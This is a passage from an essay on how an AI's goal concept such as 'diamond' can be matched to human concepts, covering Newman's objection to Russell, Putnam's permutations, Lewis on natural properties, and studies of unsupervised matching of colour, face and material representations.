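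This is a strong existence result, but it doesn't guarantee that Bob has a ready-made category of diamond. Suppose Bob's variable M is the complete X-ray record of the left half. Given that record, the right half adds no information about the left, so M qualifies. Someone could work out from the record whether the stone is diamond, but Bob has no category of diamond, and the theorem doesn't limit how complicated that inference may be.

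Christiano, Cotra and Xu also expect the most trouble when a human concept is a complicated function of the AI's internals. If the concept corresponds to a single neuron, people can look through the neurons and find it. If it is a very complicated function, the search has to cover very complicated functions, and it can then easily "make up" the structure it was meant to find. With enough freedom to define W, X, Y and Z, a program could find diamond almost anywhere. This is close to Max Newman's 1928 objection to Bertrand Russell.

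The theorem also depends on which observations we choose. Jewellers used to identify diamonds with a probe that measures how well a stone conducts heat. The probe can distinguish diamond from glass and cubic zirconia, but not reliably from moissanite, a form of silicon carbide. If the probe is one of the observations, then not every observation reveals on its own whether the stone is diamond. Even with better observations, many other variables would meet the theorem's conditions as well as diamond does, so someone would still have to specify which one the goal refers to.

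### Learning diamond from pictures

An AI that is unsure about carbon-13 could ask its programmers. But it would then need to know what a programmer is, and Arbital points out that this concept can fail in the same way. If the AI's goal defines programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and the AI then finds only quantum fields, it may not know whom to ask.

A commenter under the article, probably the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who also expressed doubts under Yudkowsky's companion article, thinks this gets the problem backwards. The commenter argues that an AI would learn the concept of programmers from what it perceives, and that nobody would teach it by attaching the word to parts of a fixed model. If the AI's model of physics changed, it could learn the concept again in the same way, though more likely its beliefs about what the word refers to would adjust along with everything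 else. Six months later, the commenter called the difficulty "an artifact of the toy example of diamond-maximization" and added that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently had the same reaction. In this view, diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition directly into a model of the world, an approach that would not work for any realistic goal.

The objection works well against the agent that believed only in atoms, since no sensible designer would build it. It gives less support to matching by relations alone, because learning a concept from perception requires labelled examples, which are anchors. The commenter also accepts that getting an agent to care about things in the outside world is a real problem.

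One proposal along these lines, from Arbital, is to show the AI labelled pictures and identify diamond as whatever causes the pictures of diamonds. The word "causes" is essential because, as Yudkowsky (2016) explains in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, a picture of a diamond in front of the camera would otherwise be enough to satisfy the goal.

But a picture has many causes, and so does its label. In Yudkowsky's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, one person puts objects on a pedestal, and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. The chain of causes runs from the strawberry farm to the strawberry, then to her eyes, her judgement and the button. The programmers mean the strawberry, but other links in the chain can fit the labels just as well. Similarly, if every example diamond came from a mine, "stone from a diamond mine" would fit them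 all but exclude diamonds grown in a laboratory.

Links after the strawberry can fit even better than the strawberry does. Suppose someone labels 1,000 photographs of stones and mistakes ten pieces of cubic zirconia for diamond. The concept of real diamond matches 990 of her labels, while the concept of "whatever this person takes for diamond" matches all 1,000. More photographs labelled by her would strengthen the case for the wrong concept. Experiments would too, because she will press the button if the AI tests a fake good enough to fool her.

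This weakens the suggestion that the AI could learn the concept again. At first, an AI may understand stones but not people, so the best explanation it can find for the labels is real diamond. If it later learns how people judge stones and goes through the same pictures with the same method, it may settle on the labeller's judgement instead, and its goal would change because its understanding had improved.

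Arbital also mentions a stranger possibility, which it attributes to Christiano. A sufficiently advanced AI might believe that distant superintelligences are simulating many AIs like itself. If so, the most probable cause of its pictures would be whatever those superintelligences chose to put in the simulations.

Yudkowsky sees some hope of solving the problem of the labeller. He suggests having the AI ask which of two concepts people meant, or training it so that everything it learns about the labeller stays in a separate part of its model. He worries that a capable learner would get around that separation, perhaps by developing a very complicated concept of the object itself that amounted to a hidden model of the labeller.

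Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider a neuron that fits all the labels but stands for "human thinks there is a diamond". They suggest that its relations to other neurons might reveal this. For example, if someone switches off the light in the vault and swaps the stone, the neuron for diamond should change while the one for the human's belief stays the same. They propose this only for the easy case, in which a single neuron represents whether the diamond is there.

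## Russell's claim that science knows only structure, and Newman's objection

If a search for diamond can define its terms in any way, it can find a match almost anywhere. The mathematician Max Newman proved a general version of this in 1928, as an objection to the philosopher Bertrand Russell's theory of what science can know about the physical world.

### Why Russell thought we know only structure

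In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell argued that we never perceive physical events themselves. We have percepts, such as the sound of a note or the look of a stone, and infer that something outside us causes them. He assumed that different percepts have different causes. If a listener hears the notes do, re and mi in rising order, three different events must have caused them, and those events also form a series, ordered by some property that corresponds to pitch. She can work out the order but not what the property is like in itself. Russell recommended "complete agnosticism" about everything in the physical world except its mathematical properties. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, compared such knowledge to what a blind man could learn about a picture from a description.

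Two systems have the same structure, in Russell's sense, if they are isomorphic. Newman's example is a map of a group of people, with a dot for each person and a line between two dots whenever the people they represent know each other. The map has the same structure as the group, although the dots don't look like people and a line isn't a kind of acquaintance.

### Any three things will do

Newman knew the theory well. According to Grattan-Guinness (2012), in *Logic, Topology and Physics*, he had attended Russell's lectures on it and helped him with two chapters of the book. He took Russell to mean that all we know about the physical world is that some relation R, with a certain structure W, holds among its parts. He objected that a relation with that structure exists among the members of any collection that has enough of them.

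We can prove it for three objects. Among the notes do, re and mi, re is higher than do, and mi is higher than both. We can pair the Moon, a teaspoon and a goldfish with do, re and mi, in that order, and define a relation R that holds from the teaspoon to the Moon, from the goldfish to the teaspoon, from the goldfish to the Moon, and in no other case. R then orders the objects exactly as "higher than" orders the notes. The proof uses no fact about the objects except that there are three of them.

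The same method produces every other structure of that size. Three objects form nine ordered pairs, counting each object paired with itself, and any selection of those pairs is a relation. That makes 2⁹ = 512 relations, which fall into 104 different structures. Any three objects in the universe therefore have relations with all 104 structures. Votsis (2003) gives the general proof in *Is Structure Not Enough?*. The proof maps the members of the known structure one-to-one into the new collection, then defines a new relation that holds between two images exactly when the old one holds between their originals. If the new collection is larger, some of its members are left over. So if we learn only that some relation among the world's parts has structure W, we learn only that the world has at least as many parts as W has members.

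Using R may seem like cheating, because it is just a list of pairs. Newman called such relations fictitious and considered whether Russell could rule them out. He took four objects, named them a, α, β and γ, and considered a structure in which a is linked to each of the others and there are no other links. A list of pairs has this structure, but so does the relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets", which is real though trivial. Russell could not solve this by allowing only important relations, because we can't judge a relation's importance if all we know is which things it holds between. Newman concluded that we must know at least one relation directly, and suggested nearness in space and time.

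Russell wrote to Newman in April 1928 that his own statements had been "either false or trivial" and that he was "somewhat ashamed" not to have noticed. He added that he had always assumed that unperceived events could overlap in space and time with percepts, and overlap is a relation we can perceive. In *Human Knowledge* (1948) he said outright that the relation that orders space-time must come from experience, which repairs the theory by fixing that relation with something other than structure. Newman wasn't fully satisfied, because he doubted that we know what it means for two events to be near each other when nobody perceives either of them.

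### Putnam's permutations

Hilary Putnam later used the same idea against the assumption that our words have definite referents. In the appendix to *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he stated the argument as a theorem about permutations, which are ways of shuffling a set of objects. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, credits Newman with anticipating the argument.

Suppose the world consists of a diamond, a piece of glass and a lump of clay. The diamond scratches the other two, and the glass scratches the clay. We can choose a permutation of these objects, such as one that sends the diamond to the glass, the glass to the clay and the clay to the diamond. We can then reinterpret every word so that it applies to the permuted versions of whatever it applied to before.

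| Word | Usual interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "diamond" | the diamond | the glass |
| "glass" | the glass | the clay |
| "clay" | the clay | the diamond |
| "scratches" | diamond to glass, diamond to clay, glass to clay | glass to clay, glass to diamond, clay to diamond |

"Diamond scratches glass" is still true, because in the new interpretation it means that the glass bears the new relation to the clay, which it does. "Clay scratches glass" is still false. Sentences built from these with "not", "and" and "or" keep their truth values because their parts do. Sentences about everything on the tray keep theirs too, because the permutation only shuffles the objects, so "everything" still covers the same three. No sentence changes its truth value, yet "diamond" now refers to a piece of glass. Adding words to the language doesn't fix what "diamond" refers to, because we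 can reinterpret each new word in the same way.

Putnam's theorem, which is meant to guarantee an interpretation that differs from the usual one, has a small gap because no permutation changes the relation "is identical to". In *Note on a Theorem of Putnam's*, Barr reports that the linguist Edward Keenan found a counterexample of this kind with only two objects, and proves that the theorem holds for infinite collections. The gap doesn't settle what "diamond" refers to, since for any word that applies to some things and not to others, some permutation changes what it applies to.

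Unlike the symmetry that made the corridor ambiguous, the permutation in the table has to change the meaning of "scratches" along with the nouns, because real glass doesn't scratch real diamond. If "scratches" keeps its usual meaning, the same sentences are true only under the usual interpretation of the other three words, so fixing that one relation is enough to determine what all three nouns refer to.

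Lewis illustrates the general lesson with a detective who introduces the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. This works because the detective's other words already refer to things. We can add new words this way, one at a time or in families, but we can't introduce a whole language this way, because no word would have a meaning to start from. The description of diamond by its Ws, Xs, Ys and Zs also relied on relations whose meanings were already fixed.

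An obvious response is that "diamond" refers to diamonds because diamonds cause us to use the word. Putnam replied that this is just more theory, since we can reinterpret "causes" like any other word. Lewis answers that the referents must actually cause our use of the word, and that it isn't enough for a sentence saying so to be true under some interpretation. That seems right, and it matters in practice because an engineer can connect a camera to a machine without first settling what "camera" refers to.

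### Restricting the relations to natural ones

Lewis preferred a different constraint. He thought that some classes are natural, in that their members really resemble each other, while most are arbitrary. His example of an arbitrary object is the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. In his view, the correct interpretation of a language strikes the best balance between making our beliefs true and giving our words natural referents. The most natural properties are physical ones such as mass and charge, and the longer another property's definition in those terms, the less natural it is. Diamond is fairly natural by this standard, since it has a short definition in terms of protons and bonds.

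In the tray example, this rules out the interpretation in the table, where "scratches" stands for an arbitrary list of pairs. It does not rule out the interpretation that swaps the diamond with the clay and leaves the glass alone. "Scratches" then holds from clay to glass, from clay to diamond and from glass to diamond, so it means "is scratched by", which is as natural a relation as scratching. "Diamond" can therefore still refer to the clay, much as mirroring the corridor put the goal at the wrong end.

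Adding more vocabulary doesn't necessarily break the tie. Suppose we add "clear", which applies to the diamond and the glass. After the swap, it has to apply to the clay and the glass but not to the diamond, as "softer than sapphire" does. Newman foresaw this difficulty. He wrote that even if we could say which relations are important, we would still need evidence that important relations don't produce every structure we might ask for. Such coincidences should become rarer with thousands of objects and words, so Lewis's constraint probably excludes most wrong interpretations of a rich language, but it doesn't guarantee that only one interpretation remains.

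Lewis accepted that some indeterminacy would remain. The philosopher W. V. Quine had asked how we could tell whether a foreign word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and Lewis thought the parts were only a little less natural than the rabbits, if at all. The difference would matter to an agent that maximises the number of whatever the word refers to, since one rabbit has many parts. Horsten (2010), in *Having an interpretation*, describes another worry, from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, that even if nature contains privileged classes, it is unclear how our words come to refer to them.

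Another proposal requires the relations to hold by physical necessity, which would exclude accidental lists of pairs. Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, argues that this works only if we restrict which relations count, which its proponents had hoped to avoid.

### Structure up to isomorphism

Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell's claim. If we know only that there are some relations for which our theory is true, then, as Newman said, we know little more than how many things there are. But Russell may have meant that we know the structure of the actual relations among things, up to isomorphism. In that case we know a lot about how the things are related, but not which things they are.

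Newman's map of acquaintances illustrates the difference. Four people can know each other in 64 patterns, since each of the six pairs either is acquainted or isn't. We learn nothing from being told that some relation puts the four people in a ring. But if we are told that the relation is acquaintance, so that each person knows exactly two others, we can exclude all but three of the 64 patterns. To pick among those three, we would also need to know who is opposite whom.

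On this reading the claim isn't trivial, but it depends on a definite relation, here acquaintance, that we haven't chosen to fit the structure. Ketland, in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification, II*, makes a similar point about theories on which reality is a domain with its own distinguished relations. On such theories, it is "highly non-trivial" to claim that a given mathematical structure is isomorphic to reality, and Newman's objection doesn't apply.

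Votsis defends Russell by pointing to how scientists find structures. We can work out by arithmetic alone that 133 plus 123 is 256, but someone who counts two piles of stones and gets 256 has still learned something about the stones. Likewise, set theory allows every structure of the right size, while observation singles out one. This is a good answer to the charge of triviality, but it doesn't show what the structure is a structure of. Votsis accepts that we can't pick out unobserved relations uniquely, and he thinks realists can accept this limit. But a programmer who wants a machine to make diamond has to rule out other things with the same structure.

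### Keeping the observable terms fixed

Most later defenders of Russell fix the meanings of words for observable things and let only the meanings of theoretical words, such as "electron", vary. They express what a theory tells us with its Ramsey sentence, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, which replaces each theoretical word with "some relation" or "some property". Ketland gives the example "Max Born is the grandfather of Olivia Newton-John". Replacing "grandfather" gives "Max Born bears some relation to Olivia Newton-John", which gives us almost no information.

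In *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism*, Ketland (2013) corrects philosophers who report that, even when some words have fixed meanings, a Ramsey sentence implies only how many things exist. The sentence is true if and only if the theory can fit all the observable facts and the world contains the right number of unobservable things. For example, one theory is that diamonds scratch glass because their carbon atoms each bind to four others. If "diamond", "glass" and "scratches" keep their meanings, the theory has to be right about what scratches what. But "carbon atom" can stand for almost anything we can't observe, as long as there are enough such things.

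This result is awkward for a goal about diamond, since two agents could agree on every observation and differ completely on what carbon is. But it depends on a sharp division between the observable and the theoretical. Ketland notes that a thumb is part of a hand, a blood cell is part of a thumb, and a molecule is part of a blood cell. If "part of" means the same in all three cases, then a relation we know from observation also applies to things we can't observe, and we are no longer free to reinterpret it there. Horsten describes people doing something similar with copper when they point at a sample and use "copper atom" for the tiny units that make up this stuff. Pointing fixes which stuff they mean, and the relation "make up" lets them refer to its atoms.

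### Measured distances inside an AI

Newman's proof depends on being free to choose a relation after seeing what structure is wanted. Someone matching human concepts to an AI's doesn't have this freedom, because the distances in both tables are measured. Suppose three human concepts are 3, 4 and 5 apart and three AI concepts are all 6 apart. No matching preserves these distances, so none is an isomorphism. We could define a new relation that puts the AI's concepts 3, 4 and 5 apart, but we would learn nothing from it about how the AI represents them. Agreement between two measured tables is therefore a real discovery, despite Newman's objection.

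Researchers still choose which units to compare and how to measure distance, and too much choice would bring the problem back. Suppose each concept is a vector with 1,000 coordinates, and we allow any linear map between the AI's vectors and ours. If 1,000 of the AI's vectors are linearly independent, some linear map sends them exactly to any 1,000 targets, including ones in the wrong order. A perfect fit on those concepts would not be evidence of a correct match until someone tested the map on other concepts. Allowing only rotations is much safer, because they preserve every distance.

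The objection applies again in full when we ask what things in the world the concepts refer to. Suppose every concept in the AI matches the right human concept. We could still permute the things in the world and reinterpret all the AI's concepts accordingly, without changing anything inside the AI or its match with us. We could do the same with human concepts, taken alone. Something outside the structure, such as a history of handling stones and pointing at them, excludes the permuted interpretations.

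An AI can also have such connections, through a camera and perhaps through text. Horsten mentions the widely held view that a name passes from speaker to speaker in a historical chain, so that people can refer to someone they have never met. If a machine trained on human writing can join such a chain, its word "diamond" refers to diamonds because the writers' word did. Whether a machine can do so is disputed, but this kind of reference would depend on history rather than isomorphism.

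### Søgaard's colour radio

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard thinks structure can do more to determine what words refer to. He was responding to a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to predict the messages. Bender and Koller argue that it could never learn what "coconut" refers to, because it receives only the signals. Søgaard agrees that understanding a word requires a link to what it stands for, but he denies that anyone has to supply the link by labelling examples.

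He argues from the fact that people everywhere talk about much the same world. Patterns of word use should therefore be similar across languages and resemble the patterns in what the words describe. He cites evidence that language models arrange colour words much as people perceive colours, and that larger models arrange place names more as they appear on a map than smaller models do. If two such arrangements are nearly isomorphic, a matching procedure can pair their items without being given any example pairs.

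Søgaard imagines a radio tuned to a talk station, with a language model inside and a single-pixel camera. From the talk alone, the radio learns that "violet" is close to "purple" and further from "yellow". By matching this arrangement of colour words to the camera's own arrangement of colours, the radio can work out which pixel values "violet" refers to, even though nobody has ever shown it something violet and said the word.

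This is a good reply to anyone who thinks reference requires labelled examples, but it doesn't overcome Newman's objection, because the camera is already connected to the world. Light of a certain wavelength causes a certain pixel value, and the radio's word refers to a colour because of that causal link, which the matching procedure didn't create. Without the camera, the same arrangement of words would fit anything with that structure. Søgaard might answer that grounding a word in a perceptual representation is enough, since he doesn't require a direct link to physical things. That isn't enough for a goal about real diamond, because a convincing photograph would produce the same representation.

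His own experiment also uses some labels. He learned a linear map from a vision model to a language model using a few known pairs of images and words, then tested it on others. For 68% of the test images, the right word was among the 100 nearest, out of 79,059 candidates. That is far better than chance and supports the claim that the two spaces are similar. It is weaker evidence that a machine could find the match without any known pairs, as the radio must.

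Søgaard says the radio will succeed unless the colour words are equally spaced on a sphere. That exception is too narrow, because any symmetry leaves a tie, as it did for the four materials on the rectangle. If the two arrangements are only nearly isomorphic, a near-symmetry can also make the radio fail.

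## Nine colours on a ring: several matches that fit equally well

Xu and Kanan studied the kind of tie between matches that could cause errors in Søgaard's radio, using nine colours from a published brain-imaging experiment. The colours are evenly spaced hues, all equally bright and fully saturated.

### Eighteen matches with the same score

The HSV model, a common way to describe colours, arranges them in a cylinder. Hue is the angle around the axis, saturation is the distance from the axis, and value (roughly, brightness) is the height. The nine colours lie on the rim, 40 degrees apart. If the rim has a radius of 1, red is 0.68 from two of the other colours, 1.29 from two, 1.73 from two and 1.97 from two. Every other colour has the same list of distances.

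Turning the ring by any multiple of 40 degrees preserves all the distances, and so does reflecting it. Two copies of the ring therefore have 18 perfect matches, of which one is correct. Any particular colour is matched to its true partner in only two of the 18, which is no better than guessing among nine. One anchor isn't enough, because we can fix red and still flip the ring about it, but a second anchor leaves only the correct match.

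To test whether more computation would help, Xu and Kanan ran the matching program on a simulated ring and raised the number of starting guesses from 5 to 320. They measured the error as the distance between each colour and the colour it was matched to, divided by the set's diameter. The average error went from 0.638 to 0.623. Picking one of the 18 equally good matches at random would give about 0.64.

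The program worked as intended, returning one of the 18 matches, with zero mismatch, in all 300 repetitions. With nine irregularly placed points and the same amount of noise, it found the correct match however few starts it had. Adding more hues doesn't help either, because the ring is still symmetric with 72 of them. Varying the saturation and brightness does help, even with only nine colours, because it moves some of them off the ring.

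These matches fit equally well under the HSV model but not under people's own judgements. On Xu and Kanan's scale, rotating the ring worsens the fit by at most 0.003 in the model but 0.26 in the judgements. With those judgements, the program's success rate rose from 62% to 100% as the number of starts increased, so its earlier failures came from too little search.

### Cheap mistakes and catastrophic ones

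An experimenter could check for such ties before collecting data by finding the wrong relabelling that changes the table of distances least. If even that one changes the table a lot, the correct match should be safe.

Xu and Kanan tried this check on the nine colours and on a set of 93 colours from another experiment. They measured distances in CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distance reflects how different two colours look. The smallest change that any wrong relabelling made to the table was 0.0794 of its overall size for the nine colours and only 0.0025 for the 93. The nine colours therefore do better on this check, although researchers had already matched the 93 with some success.

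The figure for the 93 colours is so low because the set contains near-duplicates. Suppose two reds are a small distance ε apart. By the triangle inequality, their distances to any third colour differ by at most ε. In a set of N colours, swapping the two reds in a perfect match therefore adds at most 4(N − 2)ε² to the total squared error. A bigger set from the same range of colours has closer pairs, so the smallest error a wrong match can produce tends to be a smaller share of the whole table. That mistake also matters less, because it only confuses two colours that look almost the same.

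Xu and Kanan therefore propose a measure that ignores small mistakes. The *catastrophic cost* of a set is the lowest cost of any relabelling that moves at least half the colours by more than a quarter of the set's diameter. It is exactly zero for the nine colours and 0.33 for the 93. The zero again comes from the HSV model, and in CIELAB alone the nine colours score 0.159. Xu and Kanan recommend taking the worst case over several colour models, because an experimenter can't know in advance which one will fit the observers.

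Twelve tones evenly spaced within an octave also score zero, as do twelve evenly spaced line orientations and a five-by-five grid of stimuli. But 200 everyday objects, placed according to people's similarity judgements, score 0.224. Exact ties seem to come mainly from the regular designs that experimenters choose, so they should be less of a problem when matching natural concepts. However, a positive score is only an upper bound, because the search may have missed a lower-scoring relabelling. For example, swapping each of the twelve corners of an icosahedron with the opposite one is a perfect symmetry, but a random search among the 479 million possible relabellings would almost certainly miss it.

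Near-duplicates also make exact accuracy misleading. The program never matched all 93 colours correctly, because it always swapped at least one near-duplicate pair. But as the number of starts increased, the average error fell from 0.155 to 0.052, and no run was catastrophic.

### Showing the same models different colours

Xu and Kanan then tested whether a better choice of colours improves matching in neural networks. They took 93 representations from the layers of 12 vision models. For each one, they split the layer's units in half, computed a table of distances from each half, and matched the tables. This should be an easy case, since both halves come from the same layer and respond to the same images.

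With the nine hues on the ring, 75.3% of the representations gave a catastrophic match, meaning that most of the colours were matched far from their correct positions. Xu and Kanan then chose nine other colours with a high catastrophic cost, using only the standard colour models, not the networks. With these colours, the rate of catastrophic matches fell to 2.2% (two of 93 representations), and the rate of perfect matches rose from 8.6% to 52.7%.

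None of the 93 representations is exactly symmetric on the ring (the lowest catastrophic cost is 0.029), so the theorem about exact ties doesn't explain the failures. Near-ties were enough to cause them, because the two halves of a layer don't agree perfectly and small disagreements can favour the wrong match. An irregular set of colours doesn't fully prevent them, since nine colours drawn at random still led to catastrophic matches in 15.1% of the representations. The cost is only a rough guide to performance, as a fourth set of colours had a higher cost than the random draw but did slightly worse.

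Line orientations gave a similar result. Twelve evenly spaced orientations produced catastrophic matches in 51.6% of the representations, and twelve unevenly spaced ones in 19.4%. Slightly shifting the evenly spaced orientations did not reliably change how often these matches occurred, although it raised the catastrophic cost of nearly every representation.

### Matching people's colours without their names

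The 93 colours come from a study of whether different people's experiences of colour have the same structure. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, used Gromov–Wasserstein matching, the version of the matching problem that allows fractional assignments. A dark orange in one group might send 70% of its weight to dark orange in the other and 30% to brown. If Γ[i, k] is the weight that goes from colour i to colour k, the method minimises

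Σ over i, j, k, l of (D1[i, j] − D2[k, l])² Γ[i, k] Γ[j, l]

Fractions let a program improve a match gradually, but it can still get stuck. Kawakita and colleagues therefore ran it 200 times for each pair of groups and kept the result with the smallest mismatch. They also added a term that spreads the weights out and makes the problem easier to solve. Xu and Kanan found no usable setting of this term for nine colours. Every colour spread its weight evenly over all nine when the term was too strong. If it was too weak, rounding errors turned all the weights to zero and the program reported a perfect score, so choosing the smallest mismatch would select that failed run.

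Fractional matches have the same ties as one-to-one matches. In *Revisiting invariances and introducing priors in Gromov-Wasserstein distances*, Demetci, Redko and colleagues (2023) give the example of a handwritten 6, which looks like a 9 when turned upside down even though the distances between its points haven't changed. They break such ties by also matching the pixels of one set of images to those of the other, and a user can supply prior knowledge about which pixels correspond. Xu and Kanan point out that extra information helps on the colour ring only if it doesn't rotate with the hues.

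Kawakita and colleagues collected similarity judgements online from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who were colour-blind, most of whom probably had red-green colour blindness. The 93 colours form 4,371 pairs, counting each colour with itself, and nobody judged more than 162 of them, so the researchers pooled the answers of 128 people at a time into a table of similarities. They then matched one group's table to another's, repeating this with 20 random pairs of groups. They used the colour names only afterwards, to check the results.

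| Groups compared | Correlation of the two tables (one example) | Right colour ranked first | In the top three | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 0.88 | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 0.91 | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 0.66 | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The results within each kind of group are impressive for a method that uses no labels. It matches half the colours to the right partner, and for most of the others it ranks the right partner among the top few candidates. This fits Xu and Kanan's finding that the matching of all 93 colours is never perfect.

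The failure to match the two kinds of group is more surprising, because their tables still have a correlation of 0.66. Reds and greens lie close together for the colour-blind group and far apart for the other. Kawakita and colleagues think this local difference probably caused the failure, but the mismatches extended well beyond reds and greens, and overall accuracy was close to chance. In their simulations, matching accuracy for pairs of tables with correlations of about 0.7 ranged from near-perfect to chance. A fairly high correlation is therefore weak evidence that two systems' concepts can be matched by relations alone.

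The study compared groups, and pooling can hide differences between people. Masafumi Oizumi, a researcher on the study, says in the University of Tokyo's *Is my red your red?* (2025) that the team can't yet say anything about individuals. The team estimates that comparing individuals would require more than 4,000 judgements from each person. Even a perfect match between two people wouldn't show that red looks the same to both. Kawakita and colleagues treat a match as necessary for that but not sufficient, and note that large language models can also produce colour judgements that match those of people with typical vision.

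### When two models of the same data have only one match

Colour experiments use a short list of items, but an AI's representations may cover everything it has encountered. Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) prove a general result for this case in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*. They consider two models of the same kind of data, such as photographs of faces. The correct match pairs the first model's vector for each face with the second model's vector for the same face. They ask when that match can be determined from distances and how common each kind of face is.

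The theorem assumes that the possible faces form a smooth, connected surface of limited size, and that each model gives every point on it a separate vector, with similar faces getting nearby vectors. The two models can learn from different photographs, as long as both models cover the whole surface.

The two models must also agree on the distance between every pair of faces. They can fail to do so even if they hold the same information, because they may arrange it differently. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) illustrates this with four artificial neurons that encode a direction. Each neuron responds most strongly to one direction, and these preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. If they point exactly north, east, south and west, each of these directions activates a single neuron, and all four are equally far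 apart in the code. If we turn the preferred directions by 45 degrees, each compass point activates two neurons, and north is now closer to east than to south. A simple readout recovers the direction perfectly from either code. But the first table of distances has 24 symmetries and the second has eight, so no matching of the four directions makes the tables agree.

Syrota and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring distances in the data. Their image models have decoders, which turn a vector back into a picture. They move the vector in a straight line from one image's position to another's and use the total change in the decoded picture's pixels as the distance. Between models trained with different assumptions about how their vectors are distributed, these distances correlated above 0.97, while ordinary distances between the vectors correlated at only 0.71 for handwritten digits and 0.61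 for pictures of clothing. With the clothing models, the new method ranked the right picture first out of 10,000 in 87% of cases, compared with 6.5% for the best earlier method that used no pairs or labels.

This matching relies on slightly more than relations, because both models produce the same kind of picture and the method measures change in the same way for both. The shared pixels don't show which vector goes with which, but they provide a common scale for measuring distance. We have no decoder for a person's concept of diamond, so matching human concepts to an AI's would need some other measure of distance that both share.

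If both conditions hold, the correct match is the only perfect fit exactly when the data have no symmetry. A symmetry is a rearrangement that moves at least one item but preserves the distances and how common each item is. If a wrong match also fits perfectly, it takes each face's vector in the first model to a vector in the second model that represents some face. Sending each face to the one it is matched with rearranges the faces while preserving distances and frequencies. At least one face moves because the match is wrong, so the rearrangement is a symmetry. Conversely, any symmetry of the data produces a wrong match that fits perfectly.

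Syrota and colleagues also prove that having no symmetry is generic, meaning that an arbitrarily small change to how common things are can remove every symmetry, and that if there are none, a small enough change can't create one. They illustrate this with data spread evenly over a sphere, where every rotation and reflection is a symmetry. If we make the data slightly more common around one point, the only symmetries left are rotations about the axis through that point and reflections that keep the point in place. A smaller increase around a point off that axis leaves a single reflection, and a third increase away from the mirror plane removes that too. Frequency could help with the colour ring in the same way. If red things were more common than things of any other hue, and orange things more common than pink ones, only the correct match would be left.

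### Faces matched to their mirror images

A distribution can be very close to having a symmetry without having an exact one. For example, the mirror image of a face is about as common as the original, so flipping every photograph from left to right is very nearly a symmetry.

Syrota and colleagues matched pairs of face models 35 times, using a different set of photographs for each model in a pair. In seven cases, the match sent most faces to their mirror images, although the models could distinguish a face from its mirror image. Gromov–Wasserstein matching alone failed ten times. Its cost was between 0.0103 and 0.0108 for the failures and between 0.0104 and 0.0106 for the successes, so the team could not have identified the wrong matches from the cost.

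The fuller method, which rescued three of the ten, first pairs vectors that have similar lists of distances to all the others, ignoring which distance goes to which vector. This easier problem has no local optima, and its solution gives the full search a good starting point. This step would be useless on the colour ring, because all nine lists are the same. Even for data without symmetries, the guarantees apply only if the search finds the best overall match, which the method can't ensure.

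### Training that makes representations rounder

Some common training methods work against a unique match. Contrastive learning trains a model to give similar vectors to two versions of the same item, such as two crops of one photograph, and to push the vectors of different items apart. This tends to spread the vectors evenly over a sphere. LeJEPA pushes them towards a round cloud that is equally dense in every direction. Any rotation leaves an even sphere or a round cloud unchanged. Syrota and colleagues point out that when these methods give two models the same distances, they do so by making the vectors symmetric, which removes what a matching procedure needs to find the right rotation.

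*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves a related limit. It covers models whose vectors are "whitened", meaning that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has mean zero and variance one. The covariance matrix of these vectors is therefore the identity, I. A rotation Q changes it to QIQᵀ, which is still I, so means and covariances can't be used to find how one model is rotated relative to another. If the vectors have k coordinates, k known pairs of matching vectors are enough to determine the rotation, as long as the paired vectors within each model are linearly independent.

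Other features of the data may reveal the rotation without any pairs. For example, three equal, whitened clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle have the same covariance under any rotation, but only rotations by multiples of 120 degrees map the clusters onto each other. If the clusters also differ in shape, even those rotations can be told apart. How well this works in practice depends on how much of this unevenness remains after training, since a perfectly even sphere would have none.

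### One mineral among many

For a concept like diamond, near-duplicates such as cubic zirconia and moissanite are probably a bigger problem than large symmetries. Minerals differ in hardness, colour, density, price and use, and we have no reason to think we could rotate the whole collection onto itself. But swapping diamond with one of its near-duplicates would make the match only slightly worse.

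Adding more concepts can help distinguish two that are close together. Let δ be the difference between diamond's and moissanite's distances to some third mineral, and let s be the typical error in the AI's distances. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance that swapping the two minerals scores better than the correct match is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds √(Σδ²/2)/s, summing over all the other minerals. Suppose δ is typically a fifth of s. With 100 other minerals, the swap scores better about 8% of the time, and with 400, about 0.2%.

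But the errors are unlikely to be independent. If the AI learned about moissanite mostly from jewellery advertisements, its concept of moissanite may have shifted towards our concept of diamond. The distances from moissanite to other concepts then all change together, so comparing it with more minerals doesn't average the error away. Adding more concepts also brings in closer neighbours, such as separate units for laboratory-grown diamonds and diamond-coated tools.

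Liao, Sawayama and Xiao (2024), in *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception*, showed 16 people 72 computer-generated images of similar-looking materials (soaps, rocks, squishy toys and blends of these). The participants arranged the images by similarity and also described them in words, which a language model turned into embeddings. The average similarity tables from the two tasks had a correlation of 0.74, and Gromov–Wasserstein matching got the broad categories roughly right. But it matched only 12.5% of the images to their own descriptions, and the errors were mostly between materials that looked alike. The blends make this a hard test, and words probably leave out some of what people see, so near-duplicates are probably not the only cause of the errors.

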